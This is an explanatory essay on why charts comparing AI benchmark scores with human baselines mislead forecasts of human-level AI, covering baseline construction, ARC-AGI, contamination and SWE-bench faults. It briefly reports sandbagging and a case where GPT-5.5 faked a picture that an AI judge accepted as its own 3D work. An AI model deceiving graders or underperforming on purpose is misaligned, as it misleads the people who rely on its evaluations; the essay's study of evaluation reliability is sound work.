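# Why comparing AI with human performance on benchmarks misleads forecasts of human-level AI

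## Charts of machine scores against a human line

People who want to know how close AI has come to human ability often start from a line chart that plots AI test scores by year, with a horizontal line showing how well people do on the same tests. A well-known example appeared in TIME magazine in August 2023, in Will Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. Its curves for handwriting, speech, images, reading and computer code climb towards the human line, and several cross it, with steeper climbs on newer tests. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Science Says AI Isn't as Smart as You (Think)* sums up what most readers conclude from such a chart, which is that AI systems have overtaken humans in many cognitive areas.

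Each curve shows scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. MNIST, the oldest on the chart, tests whether a system can identify handwritten digits. SQuAD consists of questions about passages of text, and HumanEval consists of programming problems. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes benchmarks as steering progress as well as measuring it, because the recognition that comes with a record score influences what researchers work on.

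The human line on a chart marks the human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the benchmark, or that researchers estimate they would reach. A system can pass this line without getting a perfect score. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best system on a benchmark of open-ended questions about images scored 84.3%, against a human baseline of about 80%.

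A benchmark reaches saturation when the leading systems score so close together near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied saturation systematically. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind that study, separates it from stagnation, where scores bunch together but still have room to rise. A system can cross the human line while a test still has plenty of room for higher scores, and a test can saturate when even the best systems are just short of that line.

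### Where the chart came from

The TIME chart used data from Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model products for businesses. Douwe Kiela and three co-authors had explained the data in a 2023 Contextual AI post, *Plotting Progress in AI*, which extended a figure from *Dynabench*, a 2021 paper by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues. *Dynabench* opens with the observation that machines used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now routinely take only a few years.

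Kiela and colleagues used the figure, captioned "Benchmark saturation over time", to argue that fixed tests stop being useful as models improve, not to measure how human-like machines had become. Their main example was GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators thought existing methods could not solve, but it saturated within a year. They proposed a platform on which people write new examples to fool the current best model and other people check them, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. They also warned against what later became the standard reading of such scores. A reader "might be forgiven for thinking" that language models had human-like abilities, they wrote, but practitioners knew that they did not.

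People kept using the 2021 plot anyway. By 2023 Contextual AI was calling it "hopelessly outdated" and had overlaid newer tests on it. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the dataset, which covers 1998 to 2023, and renames all twelve benchmarks after abilities. MNIST becomes "Handwriting recognition", and HellaSwag, in which a system picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, becomes "Predictive reasoning".

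The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, also uses this format. Its chart takes six curves from the Kiela data, adds three harder tests, and ends in 2024. According to its caption, the human line on the newer tests often comes from experts, and some of the early machine results came from systems that were not general-purpose. Many reproductions leave out both points. A single curve can therefore join a program that could only read digits or transcribe speech to a much broader system that came years later.

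The most prominent current example is the AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one chart follows eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025 against a human baseline. The chapter around it gives the raw scores behind some of the newer curves:

| Benchmark | What it sets | Best AI score reported | Human baseline |
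|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 93% | 81.2% (expert validators) |
| MMMU | College-level questions with diagrams and images | 88.2% | 88.6% (best human expert) |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a real computer | 66.3% | less than 6 points higher |

The first highlight of the chapter is that AI capability is "surpassing human-level performance".

### How a score becomes a height on the chart

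Raw scores do not fit on one chart without some treatment. One benchmark may have started at 7% and another at 70%, and people may reach 80% on one and 97% on another. The usual remedy is to measure how far a machine has come from a starting score to the human score:

normalised score = (score − starting score) / (human score − starting score)

Suppose the first system scored 20% on a new benchmark, people score 90%, and today's best machine scores 76%. Machines have gained 56 of the 70 points that separated the first system from people, so the best machine is 80% of the way to the human line on the chart.

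Contextual AI and Our World in Data scale the scores differently, but the curves keep the same shape. Contextual AI uses (X − Human) / |Starting point − Human|, which puts the starting point at −1 and human performance at 0. Adding 1 gives the version above. Our World in Data multiplies Contextual AI's values by 100, so its curves run from −100 to 0.

The same pattern appears in real scores. New Atlas, a technology news site, reports AI Index figures for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best AI result rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023, against a human baseline of 90%. By the formula, the 2023 system had covered 93% of the distance from the 2021 score to the human baseline.

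Contextual AI takes its starting score from the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so the scale depends on which systems those researchers happened to try. If they had tried a stronger one and got 50% instead of the 20% in the worked case, today's machine would have gained 26 of the 40 points between the start and the human score. The chart would then show it 65% of the way up, although its score and the human score would be unchanged. The starting score does not affect the date at which a curve crosses the human line, because a score equal to the human score is always plotted as 1, but it does affect how steep the curve is. If people score 90%, one extra point on the test raises the curve by a seventieth of its height when the start is 20%, and by a tenth when the start is 80%. Some of the near-vertical climbs on these charts are steep partly because the starting score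 was already close to the human score.

The AI Index uses a simpler scale, dividing the machine's score by the human score without subtracting the starting score. This puts the machine in the worked case at 76/90, or 84%, instead of 80%. If the starting score is above zero, this method always makes a machine that scores below the human line look somewhat closer to human performance than the other method does. It also gives credit for random guessing. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions gets about 25%, which is 28% of a human score of 90%.

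A percentage of a human score is easy to mistake for a percentage of the test. The 2026 chapter reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a system must repair, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. It also reports that the best system solved 76.8% of the problems as of February 2026, when every model ran in the same agent software. The two figures are compatible if the larger one is a percentage of the human baseline, which is what the chart's scale shows. But the summary page of the *2026 AI Index Report* repeats the jump from 60% to "near 100%" without mentioning a baseline. Readers of that page will probably conclude that AI now repairs nearly every fault in the set, which makes human-level AI look nearer than it is.

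### Why people use these charts

The charts are useful because a human line makes machine scores easier to understand. A score alone means little to most people, and even less if it is on a technical scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human baselines to such a scale so that people can interpret a capability score like 2.54. A minister or a hospital manager can use a description like "about as good as a specialist".

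The charts also show large improvements in machine performance. Scores on the same kind of problem rose from 6.9% to 84.3% in two years, and that rise is real whether or not the human line at 90% is sound. A common scale also lets readers see speech recognition and programming side by side, which the raw scores would not allow.

"Human-level" is itself a comparison with people, so no one can say whether AI has reached it without at some point measuring people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, describes the cyber-security tasks that models can complete by the human experience they require, from apprentice to expert level, and compares models with an expert baseline in chemistry and biology.

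### From the chart to a date

The curves stop at the latest result, and forecasters extend them, usually by eye, to predict human-level AI. This means AI that does as well as people at a stated range of work, so a forecast needs to specify both the work and the people. Matching a typical office worker at office tasks is a different threshold from matching the best mathematicians at research.

Suppose the benchmark in the worked case is four years old. The machine has covered 80% of the distance to the human line, or 20% a year, and has 20% left. If that trend continues, AI will reach human level at this kind of work next year.

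Put that way the reasoning sounds crude, and few forecasters would sign it. Weaker versions of it are common all the same, in remarks that AI is "almost there" on some skill or "nowhere near" on another. They rest on four premises:

1. The line is a fair and stable measure of people.
2. The tasks and scores stand for the ability that the forecast is about.
3. Past gains in score show how later gains will go.
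4. The size of the remaining gap tells how much time is left.

The conclusion depends on all of them, and a mistake in any one can make the predicted date too early or too late. Mistakes can also cancel out, so the forecast may come true even if the reasoning was poor.

For the premise about the human line to hold, the 90% figure must describe the people the forecast names, and it must stay fixed. If a different group, or the same group with more time, would have scored 80% or 97%, the crossing would come earlier or later with no change in the machine. The AI Index chart uses a single line at 100% to represent both expert validators on GPQA and the best human expert on MMMU.

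The clearest example of presenting a task as an ability is Our World in Data's renaming of a test of handwritten digits as "handwriting recognition". Journalists go further. After the 2024 AI Index, the journal Nature ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that AI can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at the ability itself. A forecaster who uses such scores to predict human-level AI has to infer abilities from benchmark results, and then infer performance across a whole range of work from a handful of abilities.

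On the premise about past gains, the TIME article does not rely on the curves alone. Henshall also argues from what goes into AI systems. Computing power, data and better algorithms had all been growing, and the experts he cites expected them to drive fast progress for at least the next few years. That growth is a reason to expect further progress, but it can't tell us how many points another year will add on a given test. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made the assumption explicit in Senate testimony that Henshall reports. He said that if progress continued at the same rate, AI could within two to three years give a wide range of people scientific know-how that even experts then lacked.

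The premise about the gap is easy to confuse with the one about past gains, but people often rely on it without looking at any trend. They compare one score with one human baseline and use the distance to estimate how long AI will take to catch up. In the 2026 AI Index, the best system on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, is within 6 points of people. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best system in March 2026 got 50.6% right and people got 90.1%, a gap of about 40 points. A reader would naturally infer that AI will match people at operating a computer soon and at reading a clock a good deal later. That follows only if a point takes about as long to gain on one test as on the other, and the last points before the human baseline take about as long as the earlier ones.

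## What the human line measures

Charts show a human baseline as the same horizontal line whether it comes from one person or hundreds, beginners or specialists, so passing that line means different things on different benchmarks. For ImageNet, a set of photographs that a system has to label, the best-known human figure comes from labels by one graduate student. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, the figure of about 89.8% is an estimate of how accurate experts would be. The GPQA Diamond figure comes from the benchmark's expert validators, and the OSWorld figure, about 72%, comes from people who tried the same computer tasks as the AI systems.

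Whether the human line is a fair and stable measure of people depends on who took the test, under what conditions, and how the researchers combined their answers into one number.

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, it was clear which human the machine had beaten. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) contrasts such matches with tests of language understanding, where researchers often estimate the human baseline vaguely and then treat it as an agreed level for systems to beat. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues traced how researchers had produced the human scores for SQuAD and for SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. At the time, the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's, and machines outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks.

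For six of the tasks, the SuperGLUE team hired online crowdworkers, gave them a short training round, and kept only those who scored at or above the median in it. These workers answered 100 questions per task, while the machines answered the whole test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 100 questions are 3% of the test, so the human score of 89% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The highest BoolQ score among the five leading systems was 92.4%, so its lead over people could be due to chance in which questions the people got.

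### Averages, votes and pooled scores

Declerck and colleagues also found that people's answers were combined differently from task to task. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged individual scores and got 80%. On most of the other tasks they took a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so they gain less from voting than this. The best of the five leading machines scored 77.7% on WiC, about two points behind the average person, but it could have been as much as 16 points behind a majority vote. Comparing a machine with a majority vote makes AI look further from a single person's ability than it is.

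The human score on the first version of SQuAD was probably too low, according to Declerck and colleagues. SQuAD's researchers collected at least three human answers to each question, treated one as the "human prediction" and marked it against the rest. If two people understood a passage equally well but highlighted slightly different words, the comparison could count the difference as a human error. If so, the machines' real lead was smaller than the reported 8.3 points.

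Pooling raises the line more than voting does, because a pooled score counts a problem as solved if anyone in the group solved it. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, held a competition for teams of people on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The teams' pooled result differed from their individual results. A pooled score can't be lower than the best team's score, and it can rise but not fall as more teams join. A machine can therefore beat the average team and still be below "human performance" if the pooled score is used as the line.

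### ARC-AGI-2, where one group of people gave several lines

ARC-AGI-2 is the clearest example of how much this choice matters, because its makers tested over 400 people and published several summaries of the results. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, looks for tasks that are easy for people without training and hard for AI.

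In the human testing described in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They got $115 to $150 for taking part and $5 for each task they solved. Altogether 407 people made 13,405 attempts at test grids, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. Their scores varied a lot but had no clear relationship with anything they reported about themselves, including occupation and programming skill.

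When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its results table had two human entries, 60% for the average of the panel and 100% for "at least 2 humans". A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, worked out a lower average. On the 120 tasks used for the public leaderboard, about 4.8 people solved each task out of the nine or ten who tried it, which is 53% or less. The same testing programme has therefore produced at least six figures for human performance:

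| Human figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 53% or lower | Estimated average on the leaderboard tasks | LessWrong post |
| 60% | Average of the human panel | ARC Prize |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate test grids, including ones later dropped | Chollet and colleagues |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids, as reported after task selection | Chollet and colleagues |
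| 75% | Successful attempts when results are grouped by task | Chollet and colleagues |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | ARC Prize |

The 60% and the 100% are what one would expect from the same people. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will solve it 99.6% of the time. ARC Prize also removed the tasks that fewer than two people solved, so the benchmark would have had a 100% line however well people did overall. The rule for keeping a task was also fairly lenient, because some tasks have more than one test grid and two people only had to solve at least one of the grids within two tries.

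The human line can be at 100% even if no individual scores 100%. The average participant attempted 33 test grids, and the LessWrong author knows of no one who has solved all 120 leaderboard tasks.

Some very hard tasks probably got through by luck. If a fraction p of people can solve a task and n people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

A task that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of passing the filter when nine people try it, and would then count as a task that humans can do. The LessWrong author makes the same point in words, and reads a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper as showing that more than 300 candidate tasks had fewer than two solvers.

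For the older ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's launch table also gives its human panel two scores, 98% by the "at least 2 humans" measure and 64.2% on average. A reader who compares that 98% with the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 would think that ARC-AGI-2 was slightly easier for people, though Chollet and colleagues designed it to be harder. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. Crowdworkers also score higher when a task counts as solved if only one or two of them solve it. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that about ten people recruited online tried each public ARC-AGI-1 task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. On the 200 analogy puzzles of *ARCANA* (2026), people averaged 69%, but 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people.

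AI models started far below all of these lines. In May 2025 the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues regard as too low to mean anything. As of 5 December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By February 2026 AI had passed the 60% line, and Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 85%, according to the LessWrong post. As of September 2026, no system had reached 100%.

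The date at which AI appears to match people on these puzzles depends mainly on whether the human line represents an average person or a pool of people. A forecaster who used the average would say that AI matched people in the winter of 2025–26, while one who used the pooled line would say seven months later that it still hadn't. Choosing between 53%, 60%, 66% and 75% makes little difference to the date, because machine scores rose past all of them within a few months.

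ARC Prize uses the pooled line because it wants to know whether any tasks remain that people find easy and AI can't do. It treats the disappearance of such tasks as its sign of artificial general intelligence. An average can't show this, since a machine could beat the average person while failing every task of a particular kind. But a task that only two out of nine people solved is hard to call easy. The average is the right figure for forecasting when AI will do as well as a typical person, and the 100% line makes human-level AI look further off than it is.

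### How ARC Prize moved the line for ARC-AGI-3

The next benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize first compared players with the second-best human on each level. In April 2026, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the foundation switched to the median human because the old standard depended too much on luck. A player who made one unlucky early choice could no longer finish some levels in the fewest possible actions. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer spoil a strong overall result. The two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time, but the human line now represents ordinary play instead of near-best play.

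Even the median player comes from a selected group, because the median only includes people who completed the level. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game everyone who tried succeeded, while in another only 2 of 14 people did. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" is true of humans as a group, but most attempts by members of the public failed.

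In the strongest machine result, from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That baseline includes only people who succeeded, so a comparison with everyone who played would put the model further ahead.

### Performance and competence

A person can fail a puzzle that they are able to solve. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguished performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability behind it. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* that researchers often test people and machines in different ways, so a difference in performance may come from how they gave the test.

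The design of the ARC-AGI-2 sessions could have held people's scores below their competence. People had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so, as the LessWrong author points out, they could earn the most by skipping anything that looked slow. The researchers also counted any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a quick skip could count as a failure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9 minutes, so some of the people who failed there may also have given up early.

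Hard tasks and hurried people explain the low human average on ARC-AGI-2 better than ambiguity does. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks have more than one reasonable answer, and allows two guesses for that reason. But if ambiguity were the main cause, machines would also have got stuck near the human average, and a score of 85% shows that most of the intended answers can be found.

*ARCANA* measures one such effect directly. Its human average of 68.96% includes 10.61 points for answers that were correct apart from a typing slip. Under strict marking, the average would be about 58%. Typing slips have nothing to do with reasoning by analogy, so a chart that used the strict score would make AI look closer to people than it is.

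Pay may also affect human scores. Declerck and colleagues found rates from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour across the SuperGLUE tasks, and no stated rate for one task. They suggest the lowest rate helps explain why machines did so much better than people on ReCoRD, a reading test with 2,257 crowdworkers. That is plausible, but nobody in their review gave the same test at two pay rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

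The conditions of a test can hide a machine's competence too. A model's harness, the software that runs it during a test, determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it saved. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its internal reasoning from one step to the next, while the human line stayed the same.

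### When people disagree with the answer key

People score below 100% partly because of flaws in the answer key. In one SuperGLUE question about what changes the motion of an object, Declerck and colleagues found that the key accepted "Mass of the object" and rejected "The object's mass". A person can't match the key on both answers by reasoning carefully, but a machine sometimes can, because it may have learned accidental patterns in the training questions that also hold in the test.

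Ying and colleagues measured how often people agree with the official answers to benchmark questions. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and put them to 117 people recruited online. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%. On a task about recognising supportive language it was 45%, which is worse than guessing. In that task, participants rated the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the official answer was "unsupportive".

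A system that reproduced this key perfectly would score 100%, compared with a human line of about 70%, and a chart would show it as far better than people at social understanding. But it would have learned only the opinions of whoever wrote the key. Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the questions are subjective, so the 69.7% figure doesn't apply to mathematics or programming. They also asked people to move a slider for each option instead of picking one, which may have affected the level of agreement. Still, for judgements about humour or morals, the usual human line makes machines look better than the evidence supports.

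People often confuse the claim that an AI is human-level with the claim that it is human-like. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like system also shares their doubts, disagreements and typical mistakes. A calculator is well above human level at long division but isn't at all human-like. Most forecasts are about the human-level claim, for which it doesn't matter how the machine gets its answers. But when a question has no correct answer, "as many right as people" has no clear meaning, and researchers can at best compare the spread of a machine's answers with the spread of people's.

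### What a published baseline should include

Many of these problems would be visible if researchers described their human baselines properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew on advice from 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They complain, citing Wei and colleagues (2025), that AI companies' reports sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without specifying how expert the humans were.

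Under the standard, a report that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were and how the researchers recruited them. It should also give their scores, explain how their test differed from the machine's, and say how the researchers got them to perform, such as the time and incentives they were given. A report without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't suitable or feasible, and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could meet it by thoroughly documenting a weak baseline.

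Declerck and colleagues ask researchers to publish each person's individual answers, which would be more useful to forecasters. Anyone could then calculate the average, the majority vote, the best individual score and the pooled score, and use the one that fits the forecast. They also want researchers to train and pay people well enough to get their best work, much as engineers tune a system before a test. They found no real evidence that the AI systems of 2023 were superhuman on the language benchmarks, but they add that without better tests nobody could claim that people were still ahead.

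ARC Prize has partly done this by releasing its human test data for ARC-AGI-2 and step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games of ARC-AGI-3, which lets outsiders calculate figures like the 42% above.

### People with tools

ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and no way to run code. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI systems should be compared with people who can use AI rather than with people who have no tools, because people have always extended their abilities with tools, and those tools now include AI.

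If the human baseline came from people using AI, it would rise as models improved instead of staying flat. A translator who drafts with a language model, for example, produces better drafts when a better model comes out. People who can see the AI's answer can also submit it unchanged, so they should do at least about as well as the AI alone, unless they replace good answers with bad ones. AI would overtake them only once their checking and correcting no longer helped. If this is the right comparison, baselines from unaided people make AI look much closer to overtaking humans than it is.

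The argument works well for questions about what people will be able to achieve. Forecasts of whether machines will replace translators should instead compare the machine working alone with translators working as they do now, with dictionaries, colleagues, translation software and whatever AI they already use. The machine has to be tested alone because an employer who replaces a translator will no longer have the translator's help. If the machine alone scored 94% and translators using it scored 95%, the human line would still be higher, but the employer would be paying translators' salaries for a gain of only one percentage point.

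For the same reason, it makes sense to let the machine use its own tools in a test of this kind. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra with the ability to write and run programs, and the model built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The foundation warns that such results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools, and that its human testers had no similar tools. This is a serious objection if the question is whether the model reasons as well as a person, but an employer would only care whether the work got done.

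Few human baselines come close to measuring how people perform at work. SQuAD's crowdworkers had about a minute for each question, and the ARC-AGI-3 players saw each game once, without practice. Workers have usually done similar tasks many times and can look things up or ask a colleague. A machine that beats first-time players under time pressure may still perform much worse than the workers it would have to replace.

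## Which tasks are tested and what a score on them shows

Even when the human baseline comes from the right people, a benchmark compares them with machines only on the tasks it contains, and most of the work that a forecast covers isn't in any test. How much we can infer from a score about that untested work depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure.

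People use exams to predict how others will do at work, and this usually works. A bar examiner can't watch a law graduate advise clients for a year, so the graduate answers questions about law for a few days. Someone who can answer them can almost certainly also follow a conversation, remember what a client said last week and notice that a page is missing from a contract. The exam tests none of these abilities, because nearly every candidate has them. A language model may answer the legal questions but lack the other abilities, in which case a pass predicts much less about how well it would do the job.

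Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that a person who has one skill often has similar skills, but that the same isn't true of AI. She adds that tests designed for humans rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised thousands of books.

The same mistake can make AI look less capable than it is. An adult who misread half of all clocks would probably struggle in most office jobs, but a model that scores 50.6% on ClockBench may still do accounting well, because the two skills may be largely unrelated in a model.

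### Why a high score can mislead

In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell gives four reasons why a machine's benchmark score can mislead. One is contamination, which occurs when a system's training data includes test questions or answers, so the system can recall answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 could supply hidden answers from MMLU, the set of exam questions, in 57% of cases, well above chance.

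Mitchell also warns that systems may rely too much on their training data. A system that has seen thousands of similar questions may answer a new one by matching the pattern without following the reasoning. Researchers at Apple tested this by adding irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the researchers added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, but every model tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks.

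Her third reason is shortcut learning, where a system uses an accidental clue in the test. One image classifier distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones very accurately, partly because doctors had more often put a ruler next to the malignant ones. It would be less accurate in a clinic where doctors didn't use rulers.

The last reason is test validity. Even if the questions were new and free of clues, an AI's score may not correlate with real-world success the way a person's does.

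Contamination, pattern-matching and shortcuts all make scores overstate the underlying ability, so AI looks nearer to human level than it is. Poor test validity can raise or lower scores, as the clock example shows. The systems in Mitchell's 2024 examples are now old. Her reasons still apply to any benchmark, but researchers have to measure again how much each one affects a current model's score.

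Scores can also be too low. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. Some of these studies show that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might do this if a high score on a dangerous skill would bring stricter rules.

### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

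SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, shows how several of these problems can affect one score. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the project's code from before a programmer dealt with it. After the model changes the code, a program runs two sets of hidden tests. One set checks that the change does what it should, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

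OpenAI knew that some of the original problems were unfair. In 2024 it had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used this set to report their progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The company had gone back to 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the description. One problem is to make a certain kind of diagram show type information, but the tests only work if the new code contains a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.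 In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs.

These defects make scores too low. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it could have gained only about 3 more points, although a chart would show a gap of 19.

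Contamination has the opposite effect, raising scores when models have seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact wording from the description, for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to give details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such an option around that version.

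Scores kept rising after the audit. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that cites a public leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June. That leaves only 25 unsolved problems, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those may be very hard rather than faulty, and a strong model can sometimes guess what a test requires. But a model could also pass by remembering the fix, and the score doesn't show which happened.

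The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among the 138 that o3 often failed, though people often misquote it as the share for all of SWE-bench Verified. The engineers didn't look at the other 362 problems, which would include most of the tests that accept a wrong fix, because such tests count a failure as a success.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then checked this set too and withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

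| Defect | Effect on the score | Human-level AI looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description leaves out | Too low | Further away |
| Tests cover features that the description leaves out | Too low | Further away |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Too low | Further away |
| Tests check too little | Too high | Nearer |
| The model saw the problem or its fix in training | Too high | Nearer |

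Faults in a test lower scores and earlier exposure to its problems raises them, so the two errors partly cancel and a single score can be about right despite them. They are unlikely to cancel in a trend, because the faults stay the same from year to year and affect every model, while exposure tends to grow as people copy and discuss the problems online. Later models therefore gain more from exposure than earlier ones, and scores rise faster than ability.

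### How benchmark makers choose tasks

Even with perfect tests and no contamination, SWE-bench would measure only one part of a programmer's job. Before the task begins, someone else has already noticed the fault, described it and decided that it's worth fixing. Benchmark makers leave this work out because they have to run the same tasks on many models, so they prefer tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to grade.

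Short tasks leave little time for mistakes to pile up. If a system has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will finish a ten-step task 82% of the time, but a 200-step task only 2% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes, as people do, will do better than this. But a test made of ten-step tasks can't show whether a system does this, and someone who uses the 82% to forecast performance on long projects will expect human-level AI too soon.

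Self-contained tasks omit the work of finding out what the task is. An office worker who has to write a report must first learn who will read it, which figures are current and what the manager really wants. A benchmark puts all of this in the instructions. When OpenAI removed some of that context from its test of office work, the models did worse.

Tasks that a program can grade also favour AI, because an AI company can use the same program to train a model by trial and error. Models therefore improve fastest on the kind of task that is easiest to put in a benchmark. This fits with *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which tries to explain why AI passes people on more and more benchmarks while its economic effect seems to grow more slowly. It points out that benchmarks are often limited to easily graded tasks, that companies sometimes train models for the test, and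 that many benchmarks compare new AI with old AI instead of with people.

Using an AI model as the grader allows benchmarks to include messier tasks cheaply, but it introduces errors of its own. The non-profit Center for AI Safety used an AI judge on freelance projects, tuning it until it matched human judges on older models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it should have produced from its own 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI systems are still poor at operating 3D software.

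#### Keeping only what current models fail

Many benchmark makers also want a test that won't soon become too easy, so they throw out any question that current models can answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the organisers chose five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong. As Wohnig and colleagues point out, this guarantees a low first score. It also gives any model outside the original five an unfair advantage.

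Suppose models A and B can each solve half of a large pool of questions. If a benchmark's makers keep only the questions that A fails, A scores 0%. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B scores 50%. On a chart this looks like a large advance, though B is no better than A. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the jump is usually smaller. Even A would probably score higher on a second try, because it will have missed some of the questions by chance.

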